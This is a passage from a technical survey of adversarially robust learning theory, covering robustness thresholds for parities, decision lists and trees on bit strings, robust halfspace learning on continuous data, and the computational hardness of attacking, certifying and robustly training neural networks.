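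### Exact learning of parities and majorities

Parities cannot be learned robustly under the constant-in-the-ball definition, but they are easy to learn robustly under the exact one. Two different parities always disagree on a large share of inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity with fairly small ordinary error must have found the target.

Suppose the target is "x₁ + x₃ + x₄ is odd" and the hypothesis is "x₁ + x₃ + x₅ is odd". The shared bits cancel, so the two functions disagree exactly when x₄ + x₅ is odd. In general, two parities disagree when an odd number of the bits that only one of them uses are ones. If every bit except one of these is fixed, exactly one value of the remaining bit makes the parities disagree. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution, where flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α, that value has probability at least 1/(1 + α) given the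 fixed bits. Every wrong parity therefore has an ordinary error of at least 1/(1 + α), which is 1/2 for uniform data and 1/10 when α = 9.

A proper learner that gets its error below 1/(1 + α) must output the target parity, so its robust risk is zero even if the adversary can flip all n bits. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns are which bits belong to the parity, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. For 100 bits, 104 examples are enough to rule out every wrong parity with 90% confidence if the distribution is uniform, and 680 are enough if α = 9.

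A majority function outputs the more common value among an odd number of chosen bits. Gourdeau writes bits and labels as −1 and 1 and learns these functions with a test from Fourier analysis. The learner multiplies each bit by the label and averages the product over the sample. Under the uniform distribution, the expected average of the product is 0 if the bit is not in the chosen set. If the bit is in the set, it decides the label when the other chosen bits are tied, so the product is 1. When they are not tied, the other bits decide the label and the product averages 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability that the other chosen bits are tied, which is at least √(2/(πn)).

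For n = 100 this is about 0.08, so the learner keeps the bits whose average is above 0.04. About 8,700 examples are enough to get all 100 bits right with 90% confidence, and the number grows in proportion to n log n. The test also works for halfspaces whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, because a negative weight produces a negative average.

Two different majorities, like two different parities, cannot disagree on only a few strings. If the target uses a bit that the hypothesis does not, the average product of that bit and the function's output (both ±1) differs by at least 0.08 between the two functions. The product differs by 2 on each string where they disagree, so they disagree on at least 4% of strings.

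### How far a small error region can spread

For most classes, the learner's hypothesis will keep a few errors, and the robust risk depends on how many strings lie within ρ flips of one. Under the uniform distribution, a simple bound holds for every class:

robust risk ≤ ordinary error × number of strings in a perturbation ball.

With 100 bits and three flips, each ball holds 166,751 strings, so an ordinary error of one in 1.7 million keeps the robust risk below 0.1. For any fixed number of flips, the size of the ball is polynomial in n, so every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense from polynomially many examples is also robustly learnable against that many flips on uniform data. But the size of a ball of radius log n grows faster than any polynomial, so the bound doesn't guarantee the same for log n flips.

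Some small error regions spread almost this badly. The Hamming code on 15 bits, a standard error-correcting code, contains one in 16 of all 15-bit strings, and every 15-bit string is at most one flip away from it. If 90 of an input's 100 bits are divided into six blocks of 15, the set S of inputs whose blocks all belong to the code contains only about one input in 17 million, but an adversary with six flips can reach S from every input. A hypothesis that is wrong exactly on S therefore has negligible ordinary error and a robust risk of 1.

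Whether a learner can withstand log n flips thus depends on both the size and shape of its error region. For decision lists, the shape helps the learner withstand these flips.

### Decision lists that test one bit at a time

Let the target c and the hypothesis h be 1-decision lists, and suppose an input stops at step i in c and step j in h, where the labels differ. The values of at most i + j bits determine both stopping points, so the inputs that stop there have total probability at least (1 + α)^(−(i+j)). If the ordinary error is below (1 + α)^(−2d), then c and h agree on every input that stops within d steps in both lists.

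To cause an error, an adversary must therefore get past the first d tests in one of the lists. This means making d different bits fail those tests, which amounts to satisfying a conjunction of d variables. As with long monotone conjunctions, an adversary with log n flips can rarely do this if d is a large enough multiple of log n + log(1/ε). The required ordinary error, (1 + α)^(−2d), is then polynomial in ε and 1/n.

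This argument still requires extremely high accuracy. For 100 uniform bits, six flips and a robust risk of 0.1, d must be 21, so the ordinary error must be below 2⁻⁴², or about one in four trillion.

Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the threshold of log n depends on the requirement that the number of examples be polynomial. If a learner can afford r examples, they guarantee robustness up to a budget of about

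ρ = log r / (4(1 + α) log(1 + α)).

On uniform data, this budget is one eighth of log₂ r, while the lower bound for conjunctions rules out budgets much above half of log₂ r. With a trillion examples, the guarantee covers about five flips, and the lower bound does not rule out a better method that could handle up to about 20.

### Lists with longer tests

Ordinary learning theory reduces k-decision lists, whose tests combine up to k literals (bits or negated bits), to 1-decision lists by introducing a new variable for every possible test. The reduction fails against an adversary because flipping one bit can change many of the new variables. With 100 bits and k = 2, there are 20,000 possible tests, and flipping one bit changes the outcome of 200. Flipping six bits can change over 1,000, far more than the base-2 logarithm of 20,000, which is about 14.

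Gourdeau and her co-authors instead describe the error region with logical formulas. A k-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of at most k literals. For example, an input that fails the test x₁ ∧ x₂ satisfies the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. An input that stops at step i of the target and step j of the hypothesis fails all earlier tests and passes those two, so a k-CNF formula describes the set of all such inputs. The error region is the union of these sets over all pairs (i, j) with different labels. For fixed k, the number of pairs is polynomial in n, so bounding the expansion of each set separately is enough.

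For this, Gourdeau and colleagues proved a general theorem in 2022. For every k and α there are constants C₁ to C₄ such that, if a random input satisfies a k-CNF formula with probability below

C₁ · ε^(C₂) · min(ε^(C₃), n^(−C₄)),

then it is within log n flips of satisfying the formula with probability at most ε. In other words, sets that k-CNF formulas describe can't behave like the set S.

Three 2-CNF formulas with 40 clauses each illustrate the proof. The figures are for uniform data.

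| Clauses | Most clauses with no variable in common | Strings that satisfy the formula | Strings within six flips of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∨ x₂, x₃ ∨ x₄, …, x₇₉ ∨ x₈₀ | 40 | 1 in 99,000 | 9.6% |
| x₁ ∨ x₂, x₁ ∨ x₃, …, x₁ ∨ x₄₁ | 1 | just over half | 100% |
| x₁ ∨ x₂, …, x₁ ∨ x₂₁ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂₂, …, ¬x₁ ∨ x₄₁ | 1 | 1 in 1.05 million | 7.7% |

In the first formula, no two clauses share a variable, so each flip can make at most one false clause true. A clause is false with probability 1/4, so a random input has ten false clauses on average, and six flips are rarely enough to make them all true.

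In the other two formulas, every clause contains x₁, so fixing this bit simplifies them. Setting x₁ = 1 satisfies the second formula, so the adversary can always succeed. But more than half of all strings already satisfy this formula, so it cannot describe part of a small error region. In the third, setting x₁ = 0 leaves the conjunction of x₂ to x₂₁, and setting x₁ = 1 leaves the conjunction of x₂₂ to x₄₁. Each conjunction requires 20 bits to be 1, which an adversary with six flips can seldom achieve.

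The general proof is by induction on k. A 1-CNF formula is a conjunction. If its probability is very small, it must contain many literals, and the earlier argument for long conjunctions applies. For larger k, the proof picks clauses that share no variable until it can add no more, and then distinguishes two cases:

- **There are many such clauses.** Each is false with probability at least (1 + α)^(−k), whatever the truth values of the others, because some setting of its bits makes it false. The adversary needs a separate flip for each false clause. The same supermartingale argument as for conjunctions, with clauses in place of bits, shows that log n flips are rarely enough.
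- **There are few such clauses.** Every clause in the formula then shares a variable with one of them, since otherwise the proof could have added it. Fixing the variables of these few clauses satisfies each clause of the formula or shortens it by at least one literal. The result is a (k − 1)-CNF formula for each way of fixing the variables. Since the number of fixed variables is at most of order log n + log(1/ε), the number of these formulas is polynomial, and the proof applies the theorem for k − 1 to each of them.

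In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues proved robust learnability only for 2-decision lists and monotone k-decision lists. They looked for a small set of literals that includes at least one from every clause. If no such set exists, there must be many clauses that share no variables. If one exists and all its literals can be true together, the formula is true with substantial probability. But the set might contain both x₁ and ¬x₁. To prevent this, the proof added new clauses that follow logically from the old ones. For example, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ together imply x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅. The new clause has four literals instead of three, and repeating the step can make clauses longer and longer. Clauses don't grow this way when k = 2 or when the lists are monotone. The 2022 proof never adds clauses, so it works for all k-decision lists.

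### Using an ordinary learner

The theorem shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can be robust without modification. For decision lists, Rivest's 1987 algorithm is suitable. It repeatedly finds a test that only examples with the same label pass, among those remaining, then adds the test to the list and removes the examples that pass it.

To reach a robust risk of ε, the learner divides ε by the number of pairs (i, j) and calculates how small a formula's probability must be for its expansion to stay below that share. It then runs the algorithm with this probability as the target for ordinary error. Each formula in the error region then has a small enough probability, and the expansions add up to at most ε. The target is polynomial in ε and 1/n, so the number of examples is still polynomial.

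The algorithm must be proper, because the argument requires both c and h to be decision lists. An improper learner could output a function that equals the target everywhere except on a set like S, and that function would not be robust at any ordinary accuracy below 100%.

The bounds are far too large to be practical. According to Gourdeau, the polynomial in 1/ε has degree of order k²(1 + α)² for monotone lists and 8^k · (1 + α)^(2k²) for general ones. For uniform data and k = 3, these expressions equal 36 and about 134 million. If ε = 0.1, a polynomial of degree 134 million gives a number of examples with about 134 million digits.

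Even these exponents appear too low. The calculation for monotone lists uses 1/(1 + α) as the probability that a clause is false, but the supporting lemma requires (1 + α)^(−k), and correcting this raises the exponent from 36 to 576. The general proof also undercounts the ways to fix the variables, since k variables in each of M clauses can be fixed in 2^(kM) ways. With these corrections, the number of examples is still polynomial for every fixed k, so the log n threshold still holds. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could do much better than an ordinary algorithm run at very high accuracy.

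### Decision trees

A decision tree also tests one bit at a time, but the result of each test can determine which test comes next, until the tree reaches a leaf with a label. An input reaches a leaf at depth d only if d particular bits have the right values, so each leaf corresponds to a conjunction, as each step of a 1-decision list does. If the ordinary error between two trees is small enough, they agree wherever both stop at a shallow leaf, and an adversary who can flip log n bits can rarely reach any particular deep leaf. Because a tree can have many deep leaves, the proof adds up the probabilities of reaching each one.

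Gourdeau concludes that if two trees have m nodes in total, their robust risk is below ε whenever their ordinary error is below a certain polynomial in 1/m, 1/n and ε. This theorem does not supply a learning algorithm. A learner with unlimited computing power could output the smallest tree that fits the sample. There are few enough small trees that a polynomial number of examples would make this tree accurate, and by the theorem it would then also be robust. The difficulty is finding such a tree quickly.

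When Gourdeau wrote her thesis in 2023, nobody knew whether decision trees could be learned in polynomial time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns trees of size s under every distribution in time n^(O(log s)), which is more than polynomial when s grows with n. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyzes a simpler greedy method for a narrower family of distributions, which also takes more than polynomial time in s. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) gives evidence that the problem is hard by deriving lower bounds on the running time, even for improper learners, from the assumed difficulty of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers use to build encryption schemes.

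### The thresholds and two questions from 2023

The following table is based on Gourdeau's summary, with decision trees added. It counts only examples and puts no limit on running time.

| Class | Data distribution | Robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | arbitrary | 0 |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | n |
| Majorities | uniform | n |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | log n |
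| k-decision lists, for fixed k | log-Lipschitz | log n |
| Decision trees of polynomial size | log-Lipschitz | log n |
| Halfspaces | log-Lipschitz | at most log n, exact value unknown |

Halfspaces can't have a threshold above log n because they include the monotone conjunctions. Gourdeau left open whether their threshold reaches log n, and the question appears to be open still in late 2026, even for uniform data. The k-CNF theorem does not settle it, because describing the region where two halfspaces disagree as a union of k-CNF formulas can take exponentially many formulas. This happens with the constant 0 and the majority of all n bits, two halfspaces that disagree wherever the majority is 1.

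Gourdeau also considered a proof by Fourier analysis. On uniform data, a learner that accurately estimates all of a function's Fourier coefficients will have a small ordinary error. A robust version of the proof would have to bound the largest error within each perturbation ball, which the standard argument does not do.

Two recent papers on robustly learning halfspaces address different problems from the one here. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) consider an adversary that corrupts the training data. Lange and Vasilyan consider evasion, but on continuous data, and they require the classifier's output to be stable rather than to match the target throughout the ball.

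Gourdeau also asks whether every PAC learner that needs only a polynomial number of examples is also robust against log n flips on uniform data, given a larger but still polynomial sample. The answer is no for classes in general, although all the natural classes studied so far suggest yes. One counterexample is the class with just two functions, the constant 0 and the function that outputs 1 exactly on S. Ordinary learning is trivial because there are only two candidates. But a million uniform examples on 100 bits have a 94% chance of all falling outside S, and the learner then can't tell which function is the target. An adversary with six flips can reach S from every input, so the two functions have a robust risk of 1 against each other. By the triangle inequality, the learner's expected robust risk is at least 0.47 for one of the two targets.

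The same construction works for larger n. With L blocks, S contains roughly one string in (n/L)^L, and L flips are enough to turn any string into a member of S. If L increases with n, however slowly, no polynomial number of examples is enough. Some classes that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense therefore have thresholds far below log n.

This leaves the question of which classes do tolerate log n flips. Gourdeau suggests looking for a complexity measure that would play the role here that the VC dimension plays in ordinary learning. The VC dimension cannot do this, because it is only 1 for the two-function class.

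## Linear classifiers on continuous data

Researchers know much more about robust halfspaces on real-valued data than on bit strings. They normally use the constant-in-the-ball definition for real-valued data. An input is a point x with n real coordinates, its label y is 1 or −1, and the adversary may add to x any vector z whose size is at most ρ. A number of examples proportional to n is always enough, and some distributions require far fewer. However, finding a good halfspace can take a very long time.

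### Robustness as a margin

A halfspace outputs the sign of w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number. It is right about an example when y(w·x + b) is positive. Adding z changes this quantity by y(w·z). If ρ limits the Euclidean length of z (its ℓ2 norm), the adversary does best by moving straight towards the hyperplane, which lowers the quantity by ρ‖w‖₂. The halfspace is therefore right throughout the ball exactly when

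y(w·x + b) > ρ‖w‖₂.

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖₂ turns the left side into the signed distance from x to the hyperplane, which is negative if x is on the wrong side. This signed distance is the example's margin, so the example withstands any ℓ2 change of size ρ exactly when its margin is above ρ.

For other ways of measuring z, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₂. It is the largest value that w·z can take when z has size 1. If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ (an ℓ∞ limit), the best attack uses the full ρ in each coordinate and lowers the quantity by ρ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ρ‖w‖₁. Here is an example with w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (2, 1) and y = 1, so that w·x = 10:

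| What ρ limits | Dual norm of w | The example is safe for ρ below |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change (ℓ2) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2 |
| Change in each coordinate (ℓ∞) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.43 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2.5 |

The choice of norm matters more in high dimensions. With 10,000 equal weights, ‖w‖₁ is 100 times ‖w‖₂. If a point's Euclidean distance from the hyperplane is 10, no change shorter than 10 can move it across, but an adversary can reach the hyperplane by changing each coordinate by 0.1.

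### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces the two Gaussian clouds on which robust learning requires more data than ordinary learning. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is normally distributed around yθ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know θ, which has length √n in n dimensions, so a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. σ may be as large as a constant times n^(1/4), and the adversary may change each coordinate of x by up to ρ.

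A learner can reach 99% ordinary accuracy from a single example by using w = yx as its weights. For 99% robust accuracy with ρ up to 1/4, it can average yx over on the order of ρ²√n examples, or use just one if ρ is small enough. No learner can do much better. When σ is at the top of its range and there are fewer than about ρ²√n/log n examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, the error of a constant classifier.

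Suppose n = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, so the adversary can change each coordinate by up to a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With one example, the ordinary error is below 0.01%, but the robust error is above 99.9%. Averaging five examples lowers the robust error to about 44%, and averaging ten lowers it to about 0.4%. If n is 100 million and σ is 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that averages examples needs about 500 of them for robust accuracy.

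This happens because each weight learned from one example is mostly noise. On a fresh input, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels, while the small contributions from θ add up. The adversary prevents this cancellation by choosing the direction of each change based on the sign of the weight, so that every change pushes the classifier toward an error. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, noise makes ‖w‖₁ about four times as large as ‖θ‖₁ but leaves the average of y(w·x) unchanged.

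To show that no other method avoids this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ itself at random from a standard normal distribution. After m examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector whose coordinates have a typical size of √(m/(σ² + m)). Given these examples, a new input with label 1 is normally distributed around the estimate, and one with label −1 is normally distributed around its negative, with the same spread. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs with label 1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Both kinds of input then have the same distribution, centered at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. With 100 million coordinates, σ = 50 and ρ = 0.5, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 49% after 15 examples.

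The attack uses one fixed shift for each label and works against every learner trained on the same data, much as the same altered images fooled several neural networks.

The gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust accuracy depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs in which each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the label's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But if the learner first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

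Their experiments are consistent with this. Rounding reduced the number of examples that networks needed on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's color photographs. On CIFAR-10, a robustly trained network fit its training images even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The network was evidently flexible enough, and the training set may have been too small.

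*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that in a similar Gaussian model, a robustly trained classifier never generalizes better than an ordinary one, and that more training data can widen the gap between them. With a weak adversary, the gap first widens and then narrows as the training set grows, while with a strong one it keeps widening towards a finite limit.

### Finding a robust halfspace

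If some halfspace has zero robust risk, finding one that is robust on the sample is easy. The learner looks for w and b such that the dual norm of w is at most 1 and

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ for every training example (xᵢ, yᵢ).

These constraints are convex, so standard optimization methods solve the problem in polynomial time for any data distribution. The problem is a linear program for an ℓ∞ adversary, and for an ℓ2 adversary a support vector machine solves it by maximizing the margin.

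In 2019, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan gave a distribution-free algorithm for ℓ∞ adversaries, which also covers classifiers defined by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Learning is harder when some labels are wrong, because the constraints may then contradict each other. In 2020, Montasser, Goel and colleagues showed how to learn robust halfspaces efficiently when each label is independently flipped at random.

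In the agnostic setting, where the wrong labels can follow any pattern, even ordinary learning is intractable without assumptions about the distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) cites a 2011 result that this holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

In two papers from 2019 and 2020, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi gave proper agnostic learners for robust halfspaces on data in a ball of radius 1, and proved hardness results. Their algorithms suit data with a large margin relative to the size of the ball. But standard Gaussian data in n dimensions lie about √n from the origin, so scaling them to fit into the unit ball reduces a margin of ρ to ρ/√n. According to Lange and Vasilyan, the algorithms' running times are then exponential in √n.

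### Why polynomial regression can be fragile

Lange and Vasilyan avoid this exponential growth by assuming more about the distribution. It must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex sets have this property. The distribution must also have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction, and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

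On such data every halfspace is robust to small changes in the input. The probability that a point lies within ρ of a halfspace's boundary, called the halfspace's boundary volume, is at most about 2ρ (0.8ρ for Gaussian data) in any dimension. A proper agnostic learner would therefore produce a robust classifier without being designed for robustness. But when Lange and Vasilyan wrote their 2025 paper, the fastest such learner for Gaussian data took time n^O(1/ε⁴), and all known proper learners for general log-concave data took time exponential in n.

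Polynomial regression is faster but improper, meaning that its output need not be a halfspace. The learner fits a polynomial p to the labels by minimizing the average of |p(x) − y|, then picks a threshold t at random and outputs the sign of p(x) − t. Polynomials of degree roughly 1/ε² approximate any halfspace closely enough that the learner's error is within ε of the best halfspace's. The algorithm runs in time n^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

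This running time is still enormous. With ε = 0.1, the degree is about 100 even if we ignore constants, and a polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. Much faster algorithms with the same guarantee probably don't exist. A lower bound matches this running time for algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages. Huang and Juba proved that, if "learning with errors" is sufficiently hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a halfspace through the origin whose error is within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the best, for any c > 0, even on Gaussian data.

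Polynomial regression may not resist evasion, because the sign of a polynomial can change in many places. Lange and Vasilyan's example is the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x_k, with k = 1/ε². For k = 100 and Gaussian data, about 55% of inputs have at least one of these coordinates within 0.01 of zero. An adversary with a budget just above 0.01 can change that coordinate's sign, which changes the output. The same adversary could change a halfspace's output on only 0.8% of inputs. Regression doesn't necessarily return a polynomial like this, but its guarantee doesn't rule one out. The polynomial may agree with a good halfspace on most inputs and still give the wrong label in small regions close to many of them.

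### Constraints, rounding and local correction

Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm adds three steps to regression. It relies on local noise sensitivity, the probability that the output at x changes when normal noise with standard deviation 10ρ is added to every coordinate. Random noise is much easier to analyze than an adversary because the learner can estimate the noise's effect by sampling.

**Constrained regression.** The learner fits the polynomial as before but adds two constraints. The average noise sensitivity must be at most about 100ρ + ε, and at most a fraction of order ε of inputs may be "isolated", meaning that noise changes their output most of the time. Both constraints are convex in the polynomial's values, so the optimization stays tractable.

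The constraints raise the error by at most order ε because a halfspace satisfies them. Noise moves any input x across the hyperplane at most half the time, so no input is isolated, and the average noise sensitivity is at most 60ρ. A polynomial that approximates the best halfspace well enough also has these properties.

**Rounding.** The learner must then turn the polynomial's values into labels. A random threshold gives low error, low noise sensitivity and few isolated inputs on average, but there may be no single threshold that achieves all three. A theorem by Carathéodory implies that a weighted mixture of only four thresholds does. The learner cuts space into four parallel slabs whose probabilities equal the four weights, and uses one threshold in each. If the direction of the slabs is random, each slab very likely contains a share of each threshold's errors proportional to the slab's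 probability. An input near a cut between slabs may not be robust, so it is important to use few slabs.

Finally, the learner removes the islands by local correction. To classify a point x, the classifier estimates the noise sensitivity at x, which is how often noise changes the label. If the estimate is above 80%, the classifier outputs the opposite label. Otherwise, it keeps the original label.

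To see why this stops an adversary, suppose that noise changes the label at x at most 10% of the time, and that x′ lies within ρ of x. The noise is spread out enough compared with ρ that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between the noisy copies of x and those of x′. So at least 85% of the noisy copies of x′ have x's label, or 84% if we allow for a small estimation error. If x′ also has that label, the corrector keeps it. If x′ has the opposite label, noise changes it at least 84% of the time, so the corrector flips it. Either way, the final output at x′ is the same as at x.

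The final classifier has error at most opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(ρ + ε), where opt is the error of the best halfspace. Its robust risk is therefore at most opt + O(ρ + ε). The running time is n^Õ(1/ε²), the same as for plain regression up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The guarantee is weaker than a proper learner's when ρ is much smaller than ε, because a halfspace's boundary volume has no added ε term. The constants are also large. The proof bounds the boundary volume by about 2,000ρ plus the terms in ε, which is uninformative unless ρ is below 0.0005. The theorem also requires ε to be at least n^(−1/7), so ε = 0.1 requires data with at least 10 million coordinates.

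Someone who buys a classifier from an untrusted supplier usually can't tell whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets the supplier change the classifier's output by slightly altering the input. If the classifier has the form this algorithm produces, the buyer can check that no such alteration exists for a given input. The check succeeds on all but an O(ρ + ε) fraction of inputs if the supplier used the algorithm. Lange and Vasilyan also give a deterministic version, which relies on the unproven but widely believed assumption that randomness does not make polynomial-time algorithms more powerful. The buyer still has to trust the supplier about the classifier's accuracy.

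### Proper learners and curved boundaries in 2026

Proper learning has since become faster. Lange and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Tikhonov and Vasilyan on classifiers built from several halfspaces. For a single halfspace, it gives a running time equal to the dimension raised to a power of order log(1/ε)/ε². On Gaussian data, a proper learner can therefore return an ordinary halfspace and run nearly as fast as polynomial regression.

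If a constant-factor increase in error is acceptable, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Its output is a halfspace, so it has a halfspace's boundary volume. But the guarantee is useful only when opt, the best possible error, is small. If the constant were 10, an opt of 1% would give an error bound of 10%.

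Lange and colleagues extend robust learning to classifiers with curved or broken boundaries. For Gaussian data, they consider all functions whose boundary volume at every distance r is at most Kr. This class includes halfspaces when K = 1, intersections of m halfspaces when K is of order √(log m), and all convex sets in n dimensions when K is of order n^(1/4).

The 2025 method does not work for this larger class. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only between two parallel hyperplanes ρ/100 apart. Noise of scale 10ρ moves almost every point in this band out of it, so the corrector treats the band as an island and erases it.

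The new method uses an extra coordinate instead of noise. The learner fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x. It requires Q to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x:

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Q then cannot increase between (x, ρ) and (z, 0) for any z within ρ of x. So Q(x, ρ) is an upper bound on the predictions in the ball of radius ρ around x, and Q(x, −ρ) is similarly a lower bound. The label can change within the ball only if the threshold lies between these two values, and the learner keeps the average gap between them small. Calculating the exact range of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard, but these bounds need only convex constraints. The full algorithm lets the condition fail slightly and then smooths the polynomial. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed the extra coordinate.

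The resulting classifier has an error within ε of the best in the class and a boundary volume of O(Kρ), without the additional ε. When Kρ is at most of order ε, the running time is n^Õ(K²/ε²). *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) had shown that plain regression achieves this running time, improving an older bound with ε⁴ in place of ε². Robustness on Gaussian data therefore requires almost no additional computation in this range. For larger ρ, the exponent has a further term of order K⁴ρ²/ε⁴.

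Learning a class this large requires assumptions about the distribution. Lange and colleagues point out that the data could otherwise consist of exponentially many points, all far apart. A function with a small boundary volume could then label each point independently, and a learner would need an exponential number of examples to learn the labels.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers learners that assume only that the data are sufficiently smooth, without fixing a class of functions. It shows that the excess adversarial risk is comparable to the ordinary excess risk plus a measure of the boundary's exposure to attack. In the worst case, part of the excess adversarial risk remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. For some attack strengths, a learner that reaches the best possible rate for ordinary error must have a suboptimal rate for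 adversarial error.

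## When robust learning is possible but computationally hard

A bound on the number of examples does not guarantee that a program can find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Checking whether a classifier is robust around a training example may be impossible for any program, or possible but far too slow. Even when checking is quick, finding a robust classifier can be infeasible.

### Checking infinitely many points

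To confirm that a hypothesis h is robust around an example, a learner has to rule out errors at every point in the ball. On the hypercube the ball is finite, so a program can check every point, though for the exact-in-the-ball risk it also needs the correct labels. On real-valued inputs the ball is infinite, and Gourdeau and colleagues point out that allowing only rational coordinates doesn't solve the problem. A program can test the rational points one by one and will eventually find an error if there is one, but it will run forever if there is none.

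For some kinds of classifier, a formula can determine whether the ball of radius ρ around an input contains an adversarial example, so no search is needed. For a halfspace, it is enough to compare the margin with ρ. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact method for classifiers whose boundary is the solution set of polynomial equations.

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, asked what programs can robustly learn if running time doesn't matter. They use the constant-in-the-ball risk, take whole numbers as inputs, and assume that a program can decide, for any two inputs, whether the adversary can turn one into the other. Even with that assumption, they found a class that no program can robustly learn in the agnostic setting, although a program can learn it in the ordinary sense and a finite number of examples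 is enough for robust learning.

Their proof takes a mathematical statement and numbers all possible proofs. The data consist of three even numbers, which we can call a, b and c:

- a has probability 1/2 and label 1. The adversary can turn it into any odd number.
- b has probability 1/6 and label 1. The adversary can't change it.
- c has probability 1/3 and label 0. The adversary can turn it into b, and also into the odd number 2j + 1 if proof number j proves the statement.

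If the statement has a proof, the adversary can turn both a and c into the same odd number, so no classifier can be robust on both. The lowest achievable robust risk then depends on how the classifier labels b:

| Label given to b | Statement has no proof | Statement has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

To come within 0.1 of the lowest risk, a learner has to label b as 1 if the statement has a proof and as 0 if it doesn't. Alonzo Church proved that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, so no program can be such a learner. Checking whether a given proof is valid is easy, but the learner has to determine whether any valid proof exists.

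Being able to compute the robust loss does not guarantee that a program can learn properly, and it is not always necessary. In the realizable setting, a program that can compute this loss and list the functions in the class can try them one by one until it finds one with no robust errors on the sample. For this function to do well on new data, the class must have finite VC dimension, and so must a related class that describes the inputs close to each function's boundary. In the agnostic setting, the search has no clear stopping point, because a better function may always come later. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner give a class whose robust loss is computable but which no program can learn properly in this setting. In another of their examples, no program can compute the robust loss of every function in the class, but a learner can ignore the functions that cause the problem because simpler ones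 are always at least as good.

These examples need infinitely many possible inputs. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so in practice every ball is finite and the difficulty is computing time. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values. If an adversary can change each value by up to 8 steps in either direction, the ball can contain about 10^3,780 images.

### Attacking, certifying and training neural networks

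In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) determined how hard three tasks are for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with 0.

| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Is there a change within the budget that alters the output? | NP-complete |
| Certification | Do all changes within the budget leave the output the same? | coNP-complete |
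| Robust training | Are there network weights for which all changes within the budget leave the output the same? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No fast algorithm solves them unless P = NP. Marro and Lombardi prove the result on attacks using the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. For any formula, they construct a network and an input such that an attack exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

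Robust training is harder because it requires finding weights that work for every allowed perturbation of the input. If a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is true, robust training has no efficient algorithm, even for a computer that can solve any NP problem in a single step. This holds even if the network has to be robust on only one input. The problem must specify which weights are allowed, since a network that gives the same output everywhere is perfectly robust.

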